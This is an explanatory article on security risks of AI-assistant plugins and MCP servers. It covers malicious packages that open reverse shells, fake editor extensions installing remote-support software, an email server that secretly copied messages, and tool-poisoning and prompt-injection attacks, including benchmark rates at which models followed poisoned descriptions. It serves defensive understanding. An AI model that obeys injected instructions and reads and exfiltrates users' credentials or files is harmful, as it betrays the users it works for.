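# Plugins and API integrations for AI assistants: hidden remote access, excess permissions and how to limit them

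## What is a plugin for an AI assistant, and what can it reach?

A plugin for an AI assistant is a third-party extension that gives the assistant something new to use, such as a connection to the user's calendar or a set of instructions for writing reports. The assistant is the application the user talks to, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's programming assistant Claude Code, or OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that runs on the user's own computer and takes requests through messaging apps. Each of them runs a language model, a program that takes in text and produces text. The model cannot open a file or move an appointment by itself. It needs a tool, which is a single operation, such as creating a calendar event, that the assistant carries out when the model's output calls for it.

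People install plugins so that an assistant can act on their private data and accounts, which also gives the plugin's developer some of that access. How much depends on where the plugin's code runs and whose permissions it uses, and the plugin's purpose determines neither. One calendar plugin may only be able to read events, while another may be a program that can access every file its user can open.

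### From the user's words to a tool call

Many assistants now exchange messages with plugins through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. An MCP server is a program that offers tools through this protocol, on the user's machine or over a network. MCP's *Architecture overview*, a guide for developers, describes the exchange, which runs as follows when a user with a calendar plugin types "Move my dentist appointment to Friday".

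1. Ahead of the request, the assistant has asked the server for its list of tools. Each entry holds a name, a description in plain language and a schema, meaning a formal statement of the inputs the tool accepts.
2. The assistant merges the lists from all connected servers into one catalogue and makes it available to the model.
3. The model takes the user's words together with the catalogue and writes out a tool call: the name of a tool that searches events, and "dentist" as its input.
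4. The assistant intercepts the call, works out which server offers that tool, and sends the call there. It may ask the user for approval first.
5. The server does the work with whatever access it has, and returns a result, often as text.
6. The assistant adds the result to the conversation. The model reads it and either writes another call, here one that changes the event's date, or answers the user.

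The model never accesses the calendar directly. Every call it writes passes through the assistant at step 4, which makes that step the natural place for a check. *Tools* (2026), the part of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification that covers tools, recommends that a person should always be able to refuse a call. It does not require this, and it lets those who build each assistant decide how users take part. ChatGPT uses installed plugins automatically when they are relevant to a request, according to OpenAI's help page *Plugins in ChatGPT*, so the user does not have to name the plugin.

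A check at step 4 is also limited to the call the assistant sends and the result it gets back. It doesn't cover what the server's code does in between, so a server that receives a search for "dentist" can do other things before it replies.

### Where the code runs and whose authority it uses

Extensions come in four basic kinds.

| Kind | Where its code runs | Authority it acts with |
|---|---|---|
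| App connected through OAuth | On servers of the assistant's maker and the app's developer | The user's account at another service, within the limits the user approved |
| Remote MCP server | On its operator's machines | The operator's own access, plus any credential the user supplies |
| Local MCP server | On the user's computer | The user's operating-system account, unless a sandbox narrows it |
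| Skill with scripts | Usually on the computer where the assistant runs | The user's operating-system account for the scripts; the assistant's other tools for the instructions |

An app links the assistant to a user's account at another service, such as Slack or Google Drive. OAuth is the standard that lets a user authorize one service to act on their account at another without sharing the password. None of the app's code needs to run on the user's computer. OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* (2026) states that app calls inherit the user's existing permissions at the other service, so an app should not be able to open a colleague's private folder if the user cannot.

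When OpenAI opened its app directory to outside developers, it asked them to include MCP connection details with each submission (*Developers can now submit apps to ChatGPT*, 2025). Such an app is a remote MCP server that OpenAI has reviewed and listed. Organisations can also connect custom servers that are not in the directory. OpenAI does not vet or certify these, and it tells organisations to treat any data they send to one as shared with an outside party. A remote server cannot directly access the files on the user's computer, but its operator receives everything the assistant sends it.

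A local Model Context Protocol (MCP) server is a program that the user downloads and starts. The protocol's *Security Best Practices* warns that such servers run with the same privileges as the assistant's own MCP component, and that without a sandbox, an attacker who controls one can execute any command with those privileges. Operating systems generally grant access based on the account a program runs under, not the tools it lists, so a local calendar server whose tools mention only events may still be able to read the user's documents and saved passwords.

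A skill is a folder of written instructions, often with scripts, that an assistant loads and follows. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that installing a skill for a programming assistant typically grants it the user's full local privileges, with little scrutiny or confirmation. The paper contrasts this with MCP, whose code it describes as running on separately administered servers. That is true only of remote MCP servers. A local one has roughly the same reach as a skill's script.

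According to OpenAI, the written instructions in a skill don't authorise access to outside systems unless an app, a server or runnable code provides it. But an assistant with skills usually has tools as well. If the user has already connected an email app, for example, an instruction to attach the latest invoice to every outgoing message can use that app's access.

Some plugins combine several of these. In OpenAI's current usage, a plugin can hold skills, app connections, settings for MCP servers and hooks, with a manifest file that lists the main parts. A hook is a script that the assistant runs before or after a tool call, when a permission request comes up, when the user submits a prompt, or when the assistant finishes its turn. A hook runs every time its event occurs, whatever the model writes, whereas a tool runs only when the model calls it.

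One installation can therefore add components with very different levels of access. OpenAI stresses that installing a plugin cannot bypass account authorisation. This limits apps, since the user still has to sign in to the calendar service and agree. It limits local servers and hooks less, because they can act on the computer where they run without an account sign-in. The remaining barrier for them is whatever sandbox the assistant provides, and OpenClaw leaves its sandbox off by default. OpenAI advises organisations to review the commands that servers and hooks start, the credentials they require and the network destinations they contact.

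### From the plugins of 2023 to the directories of 2026

The word "plugin" meant something narrower when OpenAI first used it for ChatGPT. In *ChatGPT plugins*, published on 23 March 2023, OpenAI described plugins as tools for language models that helped ChatGPT find current information, run computations or use third-party services. In a passage quoted by CMSWire, OpenAI said it expected open standards for these connections to emerge. Until a standard emerged, developers often had to build a separate connector for each pairing of assistant and service.

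MCP became the standard. OpenAI adopted the protocol from its competitor Anthropic in March 2025, so one server could serve both companies' assistants. Anthropic then introduced skills in Claude Code in October 2025. Liu and colleagues found that community registries, the public catalogues from which people install extensions, had indexed over 98,000 skills within three months of launch, typically without a security review.

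OpenAI opened its app directory to submissions in December 2025. According to the vendor Alpic, OpenAI began building a separate collection of plugins for Codex, its programming assistant, in March 2026. The two merged on 9 July 2026. OpenAI announced the single plugin directory in *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026), and *ChatGPT Web* (2026), by Tech Dev Notes, recorded that it replaced the App Directory. OpenAI is now moving custom GPTs, the tailored versions of ChatGPT that users could build from 2023, to the plugin format. Its help page *GPTs in ChatGPT* gives 11 December 2026 as their standard retirement date.

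In 2023, a ChatGPT plugin connected the assistant to a web service. A plugin in 2026 can also put instructions into the model's input and run programs on the user's computer, which is the main change for security.

### What the user grants when connecting a calendar

OAuth governs a plugin's access to a user's accounts. For example, OpenAI's *Plugins and skills* describes a Google Calendar plugin that checks availability and creates events.

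When the user connects the calendar, the assistant sends the browser to the calendar provider's sign-in page. The user enters the password there, so the assistant never receives it. The provider then shows a consent screen that lists the scopes the assistant has requested. A scope is a named limit on what the connection allows. One scope might cover reading events, and another might cover creating and changing them. If the user agrees, the provider returns a one-time code, which the assistant exchanges for an access token. The assistant attaches this token to each later request, and the provider checks that the token is valid and that its scopes cover the operation.

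Access tokens usually expire quickly, so the assistant also stores a refresh token, which it uses to get new access tokens without asking the user to sign in again. OpenAI encrypts stored tokens and keeps them out of the model's input so that an attacker who manipulates the model is less likely to extract them.

Two properties of access tokens matter for nearly everything that can go wrong with a connected account. First, an ordinary access token is a bearer credential, so it works for whoever holds it. If a copy leaks, the provider can't easily tell the thief from the assistant. Second, a token's scope limits the kind of operation, not its purpose, and the token doesn't contain the user's request. A token that permits changes to events allows an assistant to move a dentist appointment, but also to delete everything in the calendar for the next month.

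Broad scopes make both problems worse. The Model Context Protocol's security guidance describes servers that advertise every scope they support and assistants that then request them all, so a single stolen token gives access to data and functions unrelated to the task. It recommends starting with low-risk read access and requesting more only when an operation first needs it. This applies least privilege, the rule that a program gets only the access its task requires.

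### Two kinds of harm, and who is at fault

A plugin can give an outsider remote access, which means that someone elsewhere can run commands on the user's machine, or use the user's account or assistant, over a network. A plugin can also do more than the user agreed to without giving an outsider control. For example, a calendar plugin might secretly copy the names of everyone the user meets to its developer's database. Both harms occur when a plugin sends the user's access token to an outsider, because the recipient can then use the account directly.

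The scopes permit more than the user "agreed to". A scope for reading events may fully permit copying those names, but the user agreed to it only if the plugin's description or the consent screen gave a fair idea that it would happen.

Either harm can come from a plugin designed to cause it, a plugin with an accidental flaw, or a well-intended plugin that someone else has taken over. Liu and colleagues class a skill as malicious only when its implementation points to intentional abuse, and they stress that intent is hard to determine from code alone. For example, a script that reads environment variables, the settings a computer passes to its programs, may be fetching ordinary configuration or stealing the passwords that developers often keep there. An accidental flaw might be a server's failure to check who is calling it, which lets strangers use it as easily as its owner. In a takeover,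 the author did nothing wrong in the code. The enterprise software company Red Hat warns that attackers who can modify the source code of any MCP component can compromise its users.

A malicious plugin, an honest one with a weak login check, and one that an attacker takes over after its review may look identical to the user, but they call for different defences. Reviewers who search a new submission for hostile code may find it in the first, but the other two contain none at that point.

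### What the model changes

Most of this would also apply to a browser extension or a phone app, but an assistant uses a plugin's text differently. In ordinary software, a description is written for people and doesn't affect how the program runs. An assistant gives the model each tool's description, which the model uses to decide whether to call the tool, when, and with what inputs. The specification's term for this is "model-controlled". On its blog, the Model Context Protocol project has likened the general instructions that a server can supply to a user manual for the model.

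A plugin's author can therefore steer the model with a line in a tool description, even if the model never calls that tool. Text that a tool returns can also steer the model, and someone other than the plugin's author may have written it. If a stranger sends the user a calendar invitation with an instruction in the notes field, a non-malicious calendar plugin will still pass that instruction to the model at step 5. An attack that gets a model to follow instructions in text it should have treated as data is called prompt injection.

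The specification covers part of this by requiring assistants to treat annotations, the optional labels about how a tool behaves, as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Descriptions are harder to treat as untrusted, since a model that ignored them would have little basis for choosing between tools.

According to the Model Context Protocol blog (2026), users routinely mix tools from several servers in one session, so risk depends on the whole session rather than on any single server. Suppose a user has one plugin that reads email, another that fetches web pages and a third that posts messages. Even if each works exactly as described, a web page with a hidden instruction could lead the model to read a private email and post its contents elsewhere. Someone who reviewed each plugin separately would have found nothing wrong.

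## How can a plugin give an outsider control of a computer?

A plugin can give an outsider control of a computer without involving the language model. A local MCP server normally runs with the user's permissions, so any code its author has added to connect to an outsider has those permissions too.

In this attack, the user gives the program permission by installing it, so the attacker doesn't need the kind of software flaw that many break-ins depend on, such as a browser bug that lets a web page run its own code. Nothing afterwards compares what the program does with what the user wanted it for. The Model Context Protocol's security guidance lists harmful code inside the server as one of three ways to attack through a local server. The other two are a harmful start command in the assistant's settings and an insecure server left running on the machine. The guidance warns that users can't see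 which commands run.

Programmers often use assistants inside a code editor, where extensions have similar access. An extension for Microsoft's editor, Visual Studio Code, can do anything the editor can do, according to the editor's *Extension runtime security* page. That includes reading and writing files, contacting other computers and starting other programs.

### How a reverse shell works

A shell is a program that runs text commands, such as those to list files, copy documents or install software. Administrators often open a shell on a distant machine by connecting to it and logging in. An outsider who tried this on a home computer would usually fail because a firewall, which controls network connections, blocks uninvited incoming ones. Microsoft's *Windows Firewall rules* describes this blocking as the default on Windows and recommends keeping it.

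A reverse shell avoids the problem by starting the connection from the inside:

1. Code in the plugin opens a connection from the user's machine to a computer that the outsider controls.
2. The code starts a shell and attaches its input and output to that connection.
3. The outsider types a command, which travels back along the open connection.
4. The shell runs the command with the user's rights and returns the result the same way.

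The firewall handles this like any other connection started by a program on the machine, such as a browser's request for a web page. Microsoft recommends that most organisations allow outgoing connections by default because this makes applications simpler to deploy. Blocking them by default would force users to deal with many prompts about programs such as their web browser, according to Tenable's *Ensure 'Windows Firewall: Domain: Outbound connections' is set to 'Allow'*. According to the same text, blocking also has little value because an attacker who has compromised the machine can reconfigure the firewall. That argument is weaker for a plugin, which normally runs without administrator rights and so usually can't change the firewall's rules. Allowing connections only to approved addresses would probably have stopped most of those described below.

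Approval of tool calls doesn't help here, because the outsider's commands go straight to the shell.

### The command server on npm

npm is the main public registry for JavaScript packages, and developers publish many MCP servers there. One of them, @lanyer640/mcp-runcommand-server, offered a tool that let an assistant run commands on the user's computer. The security firm Koi found that the tool worked as advertised, so a developer who tested it would have seen the right output.

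Koi dates the package's first release to 6 September 2025 and the harmful update to 30 September. Vulners' *Malicious code in @lanyer640/mcp-runcommand-server (npm)* (2025) carries a warning timestamped 29 September, so the update may be slightly older than Koi thought. Checkmarx, another security firm, traces the hidden connection to version 1.0.6 in its *NPM Malware Alert*. It reported the package to npm on 1 October, and npm removed it. Koi counted "hundreds of installs" in the weeks before the update, which isn't the number of machines the outsider could reach, and neither firm names a victim.

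Version 1.0.6 contained two reverse shells that connected to the same outside computer. The first opened during installation, before the user had started the server. It used an install script, which an npm package can include to run code automatically when someone installs it. Honest authors use these scripts for jobs such as compiling a component for the user's machine. The second reverse shell opened whenever the server ran and stayed open until the server stopped.

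According to Koi, the package used both an installation script and a run-time connection so that it would reach more people. The script caught people who installed the package only to look at it, and the connection caught people whose settings blocked installation scripts.

npm has since closed most of the installation route. GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) announced in July 2026 that version 12 of npm's installer no longer runs the install scripts of dependencies unless the user allows them. npm's documentation extends the rule to packages that a user runs once without adding them to a project, a common way to start an MCP server. The run-time route is still open. Anyone who starts a server runs the code in it, so the same package would still work against a user of npm 12 who did what its description invited them to do.

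The two firms disagree about the earlier versions. Koi called the original release completely legitimate. Checkmarx's researcher Bruno Dias found that version 1.0.5 had no hidden connection but ran any command it received without checking who sent it, and Checkmarx recommends blocking every version. Checkmarx also thinks the author planned the attack from the start and that nobody hijacked an honest developer's account. It bases this on the account's details and on the timing, which fits a known pattern of releasing something safe, waiting for people to adopt it, and then adding the harmful part. That seems the more likely explanation, but it is still an inference about intent.

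### The related packages on PyPI

Three more packages soon turned up on PyPI, the equivalent registry for Python. *3 Malicious MCP servers found on PyPI* (Korolevski, 2025) reports that they had nearly identical names and the same reverse shell, which connected to the same address as the npm package. Korolevski's employer, the security firm JFrog, counted 1,600 downloads in total. Registry download counts usually include automated copying and scanning, so the number of people affected was probably lower.

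The code Korolevski published opens the connection when the server starts, just before it begins its normal work. Someone who installed one of these packages but never started the server would therefore have avoided that connection, unlike someone who installed the npm version.

The PyPI packages are unusual because their author partly disclosed the connection. The author wrote in the description, in Chinese, that the server could run system commands and that it automatically connected to a specified address when it started. Korolevski suggests that the author may have disclosed this to disguise the intent behind it.

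### Genuine remote-support software under someone else's control

The assistant OpenClaw was attracting a great deal of attention in January 2026, when it was called Clawdbot and then Moltbot. On 27 January, according to The Hacker News, a publisher using the name "clawdbot" placed an extension called "ClawdBot Agent - AI Coding Assistant" in Microsoft's marketplace for VS Code. The real project had no VS Code extension. The fake was an editor extension that posed as an assistant, not a plugin for one, but it relied on the same trust, and it too did what it advertised. Eriksen, in *Fake Clawdbot VS Code Extension Installs ScreenConnect RAT*, found a working programming assistant that could use models from seven providers.

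VS Code allows an extension to start automatically once the editor has loaded. When this one started, it fetched a list of files from the outsider's server, downloaded them to the user's Windows machine and ran them. The main file installed ScreenConnect, a commercial program from ConnectWise that support staff use to see and operate other people's computers. The outsider had set up a ScreenConnect server and prepared this copy to connect to it automatically. As with a reverse shell, the victim's machine started the connection.

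Security software has trouble detecting this because the program is genuine. Antivirus products often check a file's contents, digital signature and behaviour, and here all three could match a copy installed by a company's support desk. Eriksen says the harmful part was where the program connected. Several antivirus products identified the file only as a remote administration tool, and Kaspersky's label began with "Not-a-virus". A vendor that treated every copy of ScreenConnect as malware would disrupt its customers' support desks.

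The US cybersecurity agency CISA had described the problem three years earlier. Its *Protecting Against Malicious Use of Remote Monitoring and Management Software* warned that using such software generally doesn't trigger antivirus defences, and advised organisations to keep a list of the remote-support programs they allow. Checking whether a program is on that list is easier than working out whether it is harmful, but most home users don't have one.

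A digital signature is supposed to show who made a file and that nobody has altered it since. In June 2025 SecurityWeek reported a finding by the security firm G Data that attackers could change important ScreenConnect settings in parts of the file that the signature didn't protect. According to ConnectWise's *ScreenConnect Certificate Updates* (2025), the company then moved the settings out of the signed program and required customers who run their own servers to sign their own copies. Even so, Eriksen described the copy he examined in January 2026 as legitimate and properly signed, and a valid signature can't show whether the person at the other end of the connection should have access.

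The extension had several backup ways of delivering ScreenConnect, but Eriksen told The Hacker News that some of them didn't work reliably. Some antivirus products also flagged one of the backup files as malicious. Microsoft removed the extension quickly, after 21 installations according to Kumar's *ClawdBot VS Code Trojan Analysis and OpenClaw Security Risks*.

A malicious extension can cause large losses even if few people install it. SC Media's *Fake Visual Studio Code extension for Cursor led to $500K theft* describes an earlier case from Kaspersky's research, in which a developer installed a fake extension in Cursor, an AI code editor based on VS Code. The extension installed ScreenConnect, which the attackers used to bring in a program that steals browser and cryptocurrency data. The developer lost $500,000.

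### A tampered extension under the right name

The largest and most recent of these cases occurred on 29 October 2026, when Cursor's marketplace carried a tampered version of Anthropic's Claude Code extension for about 11 hours. Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) gives Cursor's estimate that the tampered version affected at most 5,000 users. Researchers at the security firm Phorion said they had also found it on Open VSX, a separate open-source marketplace, but Ax Sharma of Manifold Security disputes that the Open VSX version was compromised.

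The added code ran as soon as the editor loaded the extension. It used SSH, a standard system for remote login. The code added the outsider's key to the keys that the user's machine accepts, then opened an outgoing connection through which the outsider could log in. It also sent the outsider the names, but not the values, of up to 40 settings that looked like passwords or access tokens, which would help the outsider choose which machines to target first.

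The login would have failed on most machines. It needed the computer's SSH service to be running, and according to Cursor, the extension lacked the administrator rights to turn that service on for most Mac and Windows users. The figure of 5,000 is therefore an upper limit on the people exposed, and an outsider could probably have operated far fewer computers. The limit on administrator rights helped only because this attack depended on a system service, which the reverse shell in the npm package did not need.

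### When the compromise happens and what the user can see

| Case | When the harmful code runs | What keeps the access going | What the user could have noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| npm command server, from version 1.0.6 | During installation, and at each server start | A new connection each time the server starts | An install script in the package; a connection to an unfamiliar address |
| Related PyPI packages | At each server start | A new connection each time the server starts | A sentence in the description |
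| Fake Moltbot extension | At each editor start | ScreenConnect, as a separate Windows service | The real project offered no such extension; ScreenConnect was on the machine |
| Tampered Claude Code extension | When the editor loads the extension | Scripts and startup entries outside the extension | Very little beforehand, since the name and publisher were right |

Inspecting a plugin after installing it but before using it was too late with the npm package, at least before npm 12, and offered little protection against an extension that starts along with the editor. The tampered Claude Code extension's connection stayed open even after the editor was closed, and the software that both extensions left behind has to be cleaned up separately.

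Most of the signs in the last column are visible only to someone who knows where to look. VS Code asks users to confirm that they trust a new publisher, but "clawdbot" would have looked right to anyone who didn't know that the real project had no extension. Sharma pointed out about the Claude Code case that checking the publisher's name doesn't help when the publisher is real. Popularity and maintenance are also poor guides to safety. The security firm Socket, on its catalogue page *mcp-runcommand-server*, credited one of the PyPI packages with a "healthy version release cadence" because its latest version was less than a year old.

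### What disclosure means for a plugin that runs commands

A reverse shell would contradict most plugins' descriptions. A calendar server, for example, has no reason to run arbitrary commands. The npm and PyPI packages are harder to judge by what they declared, because running commands was the service they offered. The declarations "runs commands on your computer" and "uses the network" could be true of both an honest version and a harmful one, even though the two differ in who can give the commands.

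The PyPI description mentioned a "specified" address, which a reader could take for a setting of their own. OSV's *MAL-2025-191647* (2025), an entry in a public database of vulnerabilities and harmful packages, records that the author had written a fixed location into the code. The quoted description didn't identify who was at that address or tell users that this person would receive a shell. A user could have read and understood it without agreeing to what happened. Useful disclosure would have to cover who can send commands, where the program connects, and whether the user can change or refuse the connection.

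A consent screen may not supply this information. When an assistant offers one-click setup of a local server, the Model Context Protocol's guidance requires it to show the exact start command and get the user's approval. For these packages, that command could have been little more than the package's name, which was accurate but did not show what the package would do.

In a related dispute, the security firm OX Security argued that MCP's official code has a systemic flaw because it runs whatever start command it receives, even if the command doesn't start a working server. ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain attacks* quotes Anthropic's reply that this isn't a valid vulnerability, since the user has to approve the change to the settings. OX Security answered that developers aren't security engineers and shouldn't have to find and fix such a risk themselves.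 The user did allow the program to start, as Anthropic argues. But a user who approved one of the command servers would have been approving a tool for their own assistant, and nothing in the approval step would have shown that someone else could use it too.

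## How can a plugin misuse access it was properly given?

An email plugin handles every message its user sends through it, so its developer can copy those messages without opening a reverse shell on the user's computer or stealing a password. The user granted that access, and the plugin needs it to work.

Misuse may come from hidden behaviour in the plugin's code, text that steers the model, or a combination of tools that are harmless separately. Different people have a chance of noticing it in each case.

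### The email plugin that kept copies

Companies use Postmark to send emails such as password resets, receipts and newsletters. Its owner, ActiveCampaign, was developing an MCP server on GitHub so that assistants could use the service too. Semgrep's *So the first malicious MCP server has been found on npm* (2025) lists the server's four tools: two that send emails, one that lists templates and one that reports delivery statistics. None gave access to account or payment details, so the server seemed low-risk.

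ActiveCampaign had not published the server on npm. Another developer copied the code and uploaded it there under the same name, postmark-mcp. The upload was on 15 September 2025, and the developer maintained 31 other packages (The Hacker News, 2025). Koi, which discovered the misuse, found that the developer's GitHub profile had a real name and many ordinary projects.

Koi counted fifteen versions that worked as they should. Version 1.0.16, released on 17 September, had an extra line of code that added the developer's address to the BCC (blind carbon copy) field of every outgoing email. An address in that field receives the message, but the other recipients can't see the address.

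If a user asked an assistant to email an invoice to a customer, the following happened:

1. The model wrote a call to the sending tool with the customer's address, a subject and the text, all of them correct.
2. The assistant passed the call to the server, perhaps after asking the user to approve it.
3. The server added the developer's address and sent the request to Postmark with the user's own credential.
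4. Postmark delivered both copies and reported success, and the server passed that result back.

The harm happened at step 3, after the call had left both the model and the assistant. A more cautious model would have written the same call, and a careful user would have approved it. Koi's account blurs this point by warning that an assistant will follow a tool's instructions to copy everything to a stranger. That can happen, but it is a different attack, because here the model received no information about the copy.

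Koi published its findings on 25 September. The developer didn't answer Koi's questions and deleted the package from npm. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025) also dates the harmful change to version 1.0.16, and ReversingLabs' *postmark-mcp* labels a later version, 1.0.18, as malware.

All fifteen clean versions appeared within about two days, which doesn't fit well with Koi's presentation of the case as a warning about tools that people have relied on for months. People more likely trusted the tool because of its familiar name, working code and developer's profile than because of a long record of use. The list of fifteen versions may have looked like such a record to someone who didn't check the dates.

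### How many people the copied emails affected

The Hacker News gives a total of 1,643 downloads, while Koi reported about 1,500 a week. In what it called a guess, Koi assumed that 20% of those were in active use, representing about 300 organisations, and that each organisation sent 10 to 50 emails a day. The developer would then have received 3,000 to 15,000 emails daily. Only the download figure in this estimate is measured, and the estimate treats every active download as a separate organisation.

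As with the PyPI packages, automated downloads inflate the total, and npm's *numeric precision matters* warns against reading it as a number of users. More recently, researchers at the security firm Tenable found that each new version of a package draws 100 to 150 automated downloads, according to ReversingLabs. At that rate, the fifteen clean versions and the first harmful one would have drawn 1,600 to 2,400 downloads even with no users.

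Tenable's rate makes the 1,643 downloads weak evidence for 300 affected organisations, and neither Koi nor Postmark names a victim. But the rate comes from other packages, so it doesn't rule out that some people lost emails.

Postmark was the only party outside the user's computer that received both the email and the extra address. It had little reason to object, because a blind copy is an ordinary feature, the credential was valid, and permission to send email covered the copy too. Someone looking for such a pattern might have noticed the same unfamiliar address in emails from unrelated customers. Postmark said its own service remained secure and told users of the package to check their email logs.

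Reviewing the code was more likely to expose the problem. Semgrep notes that the developer did not try to disguise the added line, so anyone who compared the npm package with the original on GitHub could have found it. Koi says its own product flagged the package for a change in behaviour in version 1.0.16.

### Tool poisoning: directions in a description

In tool poisoning, an attacker puts instructions for the model in a tool's description, and the model makes the harmful call itself. Users typically see a shortened description or none at all. The missing safeguard is a check that the description contains no instructions unrelated to the tool.

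The security firm Invariant Labs named the attack on 1 April 2025. Its *MCP Security Notification* (2025) describes two experiments with Cursor. In the first, a malicious server offered a tool that added two numbers. The tool's description contained instructions for the model to read a settings file, which often holds credentials for other servers, and a private key for remote login. The instructions also called for the model to pass their contents to the tool in an extra input and distract the user with an explanation of arithmetic. The model read the files and sent their contents to the server.

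Cursor asked the user to confirm the call, but the confirmation screen mainly showed the tool's name. Even the expanded view didn't show the whole input, so the user approved an addition without being able to see that the call also contained the stolen key.

The second experiment used two servers. A trusted one offered a tool for sending email, and a malicious one again offered an addition tool. This time the addition tool's description claimed that, for technical reasons, all emails had to go to a particular address. When the user asked the assistant to email someone, the model used the trusted server's tool to send the message to the attacker instead, without ever calling the malicious tool. Invariant Labs calls this shadowing.

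Shadowing has a similar result to the postmark-mcp case, but here the wrong address was in the call itself, so a confirmation screen showing the recipient would have given the user a fair chance to stop the call.

Attackers have since tried this outside the laboratory. *Deadbugz* (Fogel, 2026) describes a campaign that Pillar Security found in August 2026. Someone was spreading a malicious MCP server through GitHub pull requests, which are proposed changes to other people's projects. The server offered text formatting and summaries, and behaved harmlessly for the first three tool calls. It then changed its instructions to the model, directing the model to look for login keys, cloud credentials and the user's command history. A test that made only one or two calls would have missed the change.

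### How often models follow poisoned descriptions

The most detailed recent measurement comes from *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026), by two researchers at the software monitoring company Dynatrace. In July 2026, they tested 18 models against 45 attack scenarios. They ran each combination in 12 set-ups, 11 using frameworks (code libraries for building assistants) and one connecting directly to OpenAI's programming interface, for a total of 9,720 tests.

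Each test connected the model to a legitimate server, which could read and write files and exchange data with web addresses, and a malicious server, which supplied the poisoned text. The researchers put a secret in a shared folder, gave the model an ordinary request, and set up a web server to record anything that arrived at the attacker's address. An attack counted as successful if the model issued a call that served the attacker, such as one containing that address or the secret, or if the web server recorded a request.

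Attacks succeeded in 2,113 of the 9,215 tests that produced a result, or 22.9%. The rate depended heavily on the model, as this selection shows:

| Model | Developer | Successful attacks | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 2 of 465 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8 of 530 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 10 of 527 | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 19 of 534 | 3.6% |
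| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 44 of 354 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | 77 of 530 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 3 | Mistral | 233 of 533 | 43.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek | 233 of 529 | 44.0% |
| Nova Pro | Amazon | 245 of 493 | 49.7% |

The tests counted as "successful" had outcomes of different severity. The secret reached the web server in 255 tests, about 3% of the total. In another 487, a request arrived without the secret. Most of the other successful tests could not have produced a request, often because the model had called a tool on the malicious server, which only recorded the call. A real attacker would already have had whatever that call contained, so 3% underestimates how often data would leak. However, 22.9% is too high as a figure for confirmed theft.

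According to Acharya and Gupta (2026), in *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents*, an earlier benchmark, MCPTox, found an attack success rate of 72.8% for OpenAI's o1-mini. They explain that the attack exploits a capable model's skill at following instructions, which suggests that better models should be easier to fool. Shaikh and Montaruli raise the same possibility, but their results don't show a consistent trend. Anthropic's newer models resisted far more often than its older ones, while Mistral Large 3 did worse than Mistral Large 2 (43.7% against 21.6%). The MCPTox figure isn't directly comparable with these results because it counts calls that a model intended to make, whether or not they ran.

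In four of the ten successful attacks on Claude Sonnet 5, the model identified the text as a prompt injection but still made the harmful call. An assistant's maker therefore can't treat a warning in the model's output as proof that the model refused.

A determined attacker would probably succeed more often than these tests suggest. The scenarios used published techniques, which may have been in some models' training data, and every model was tested on the same texts, whereas an attacker can choose whichever text works best. Instructions in Chinese or German that presented the theft as a compliance step succeeded 66% of the time. *MCPThreatHive* (2026) warns that unusual characters can hide instructions from human reviewers, but the attack failed in all 209 of Shaikh and Montaruli's tests with this kind of encoding.

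Some of the low rates could reflect poor tool use rather than resistance, because the researchers didn't measure how often each model completed its task without an attack. This is less of a concern for Claude Opus 4.8, which explicitly refused 223 times and cited the poisoned description. The study also tested libraries rather than finished assistants such as ChatGPT, whose makers may add their own checks.

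### Who is supposed to check the descriptions?

An assistant receives the full description before the model does, so the assistant's maker could inspect the text or show it to the user. None of the frameworks that Shaikh and Montaruli examined did either on purpose. Attacks succeeded between 23.4% and 26.1% of the time in nine of the 12 set-ups. Two others had lower rates unintentionally. Pydantic AI, at 16.6%, rejects a second tool with the same name as an existing one, which blocked some scenarios. AG2, at 4.6%, rarely completed the outgoing call that the attacker wanted.

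The researchers also built a simple check for suspicious wording, encoded text and unusual length. It rejected 20 of the 45 scenarios and wrongly flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions. Six of those nine only advised the model to use a related tool instead, which is normal in a description.

They sent five reports of the problem to four organisations, which rejected all five. The maintainers of MCP's official code libraries replied that assistants should review tool calls. LangChain, the most downloaded of the frameworks, said its library was supposed to pass descriptions on unchanged. Microsoft answered that the attacker must already control a server that its documentation describes as trusted. deepset, which makes the Haystack framework, expects users to vet outside servers, but promised to explain this more clearly.

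Each answer is reasonable for that organisation's own part of the system. Together they leave the job to whoever connects the server, who often can't see the text. Microsoft (2026) similarly advises its business customers to review changes to tool descriptions as strictly as changes to the standing instructions they write for their assistants. A company with a security team may be able to do that, but someone who installs a calendar plugin at home probably won't.

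The connected service is even less able to detect the misuse. In Invariant Labs' email experiment, it would have received a normal request to send one message to one address, with nothing to show that the user had named someone else.

### When harmless tools become harmful together

Every request that reached the attacker's address came through the legitimate server's web tools, so Shaikh and Montaruli's malicious server didn't need its own way to reach that address. Acharya and Gupta use the term "capability chaining" for combining individually harmless tools like this.

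Suppose an office manager has a plugin that reads files in a work folder and another that sends messages. A builder has sent a quote, which the manager saved in that folder. The manager asks the assistant to find the total and send it to a colleague, Sam. Hidden in the quote's small print is a direction to send the company's salary list to an outside address. A model that follows it makes four calls:

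| Tool call | Why it seems acceptable by itself |
|---|---|
| Read the builder's quote | The manager asked for it |
| Read the salary list | The plugin has permission to read the whole folder |
| Send the total to Sam | The manager asked for it |
| Send the salary list to the outside address | The plugin has permission to message anyone |

Both plugins work as described. The theft needs both of them, because the file plugin can't send anything and the messaging plugin can't open files. The model reads the salary list into the conversation with one and copies it into a message with the other. The theft would fail if the salary list were in a folder the file plugin couldn't read, or if the messaging plugin could message only colleagues.

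*MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) describes a published case with the same structure. A developer used an assistant to read a public GitHub repository that contained a file with malicious instructions. The assistant followed them and used a second tool to send out data from the developer's private repositories. Ordinary program isolation didn't prevent this because the assistant had permission to access the private data.

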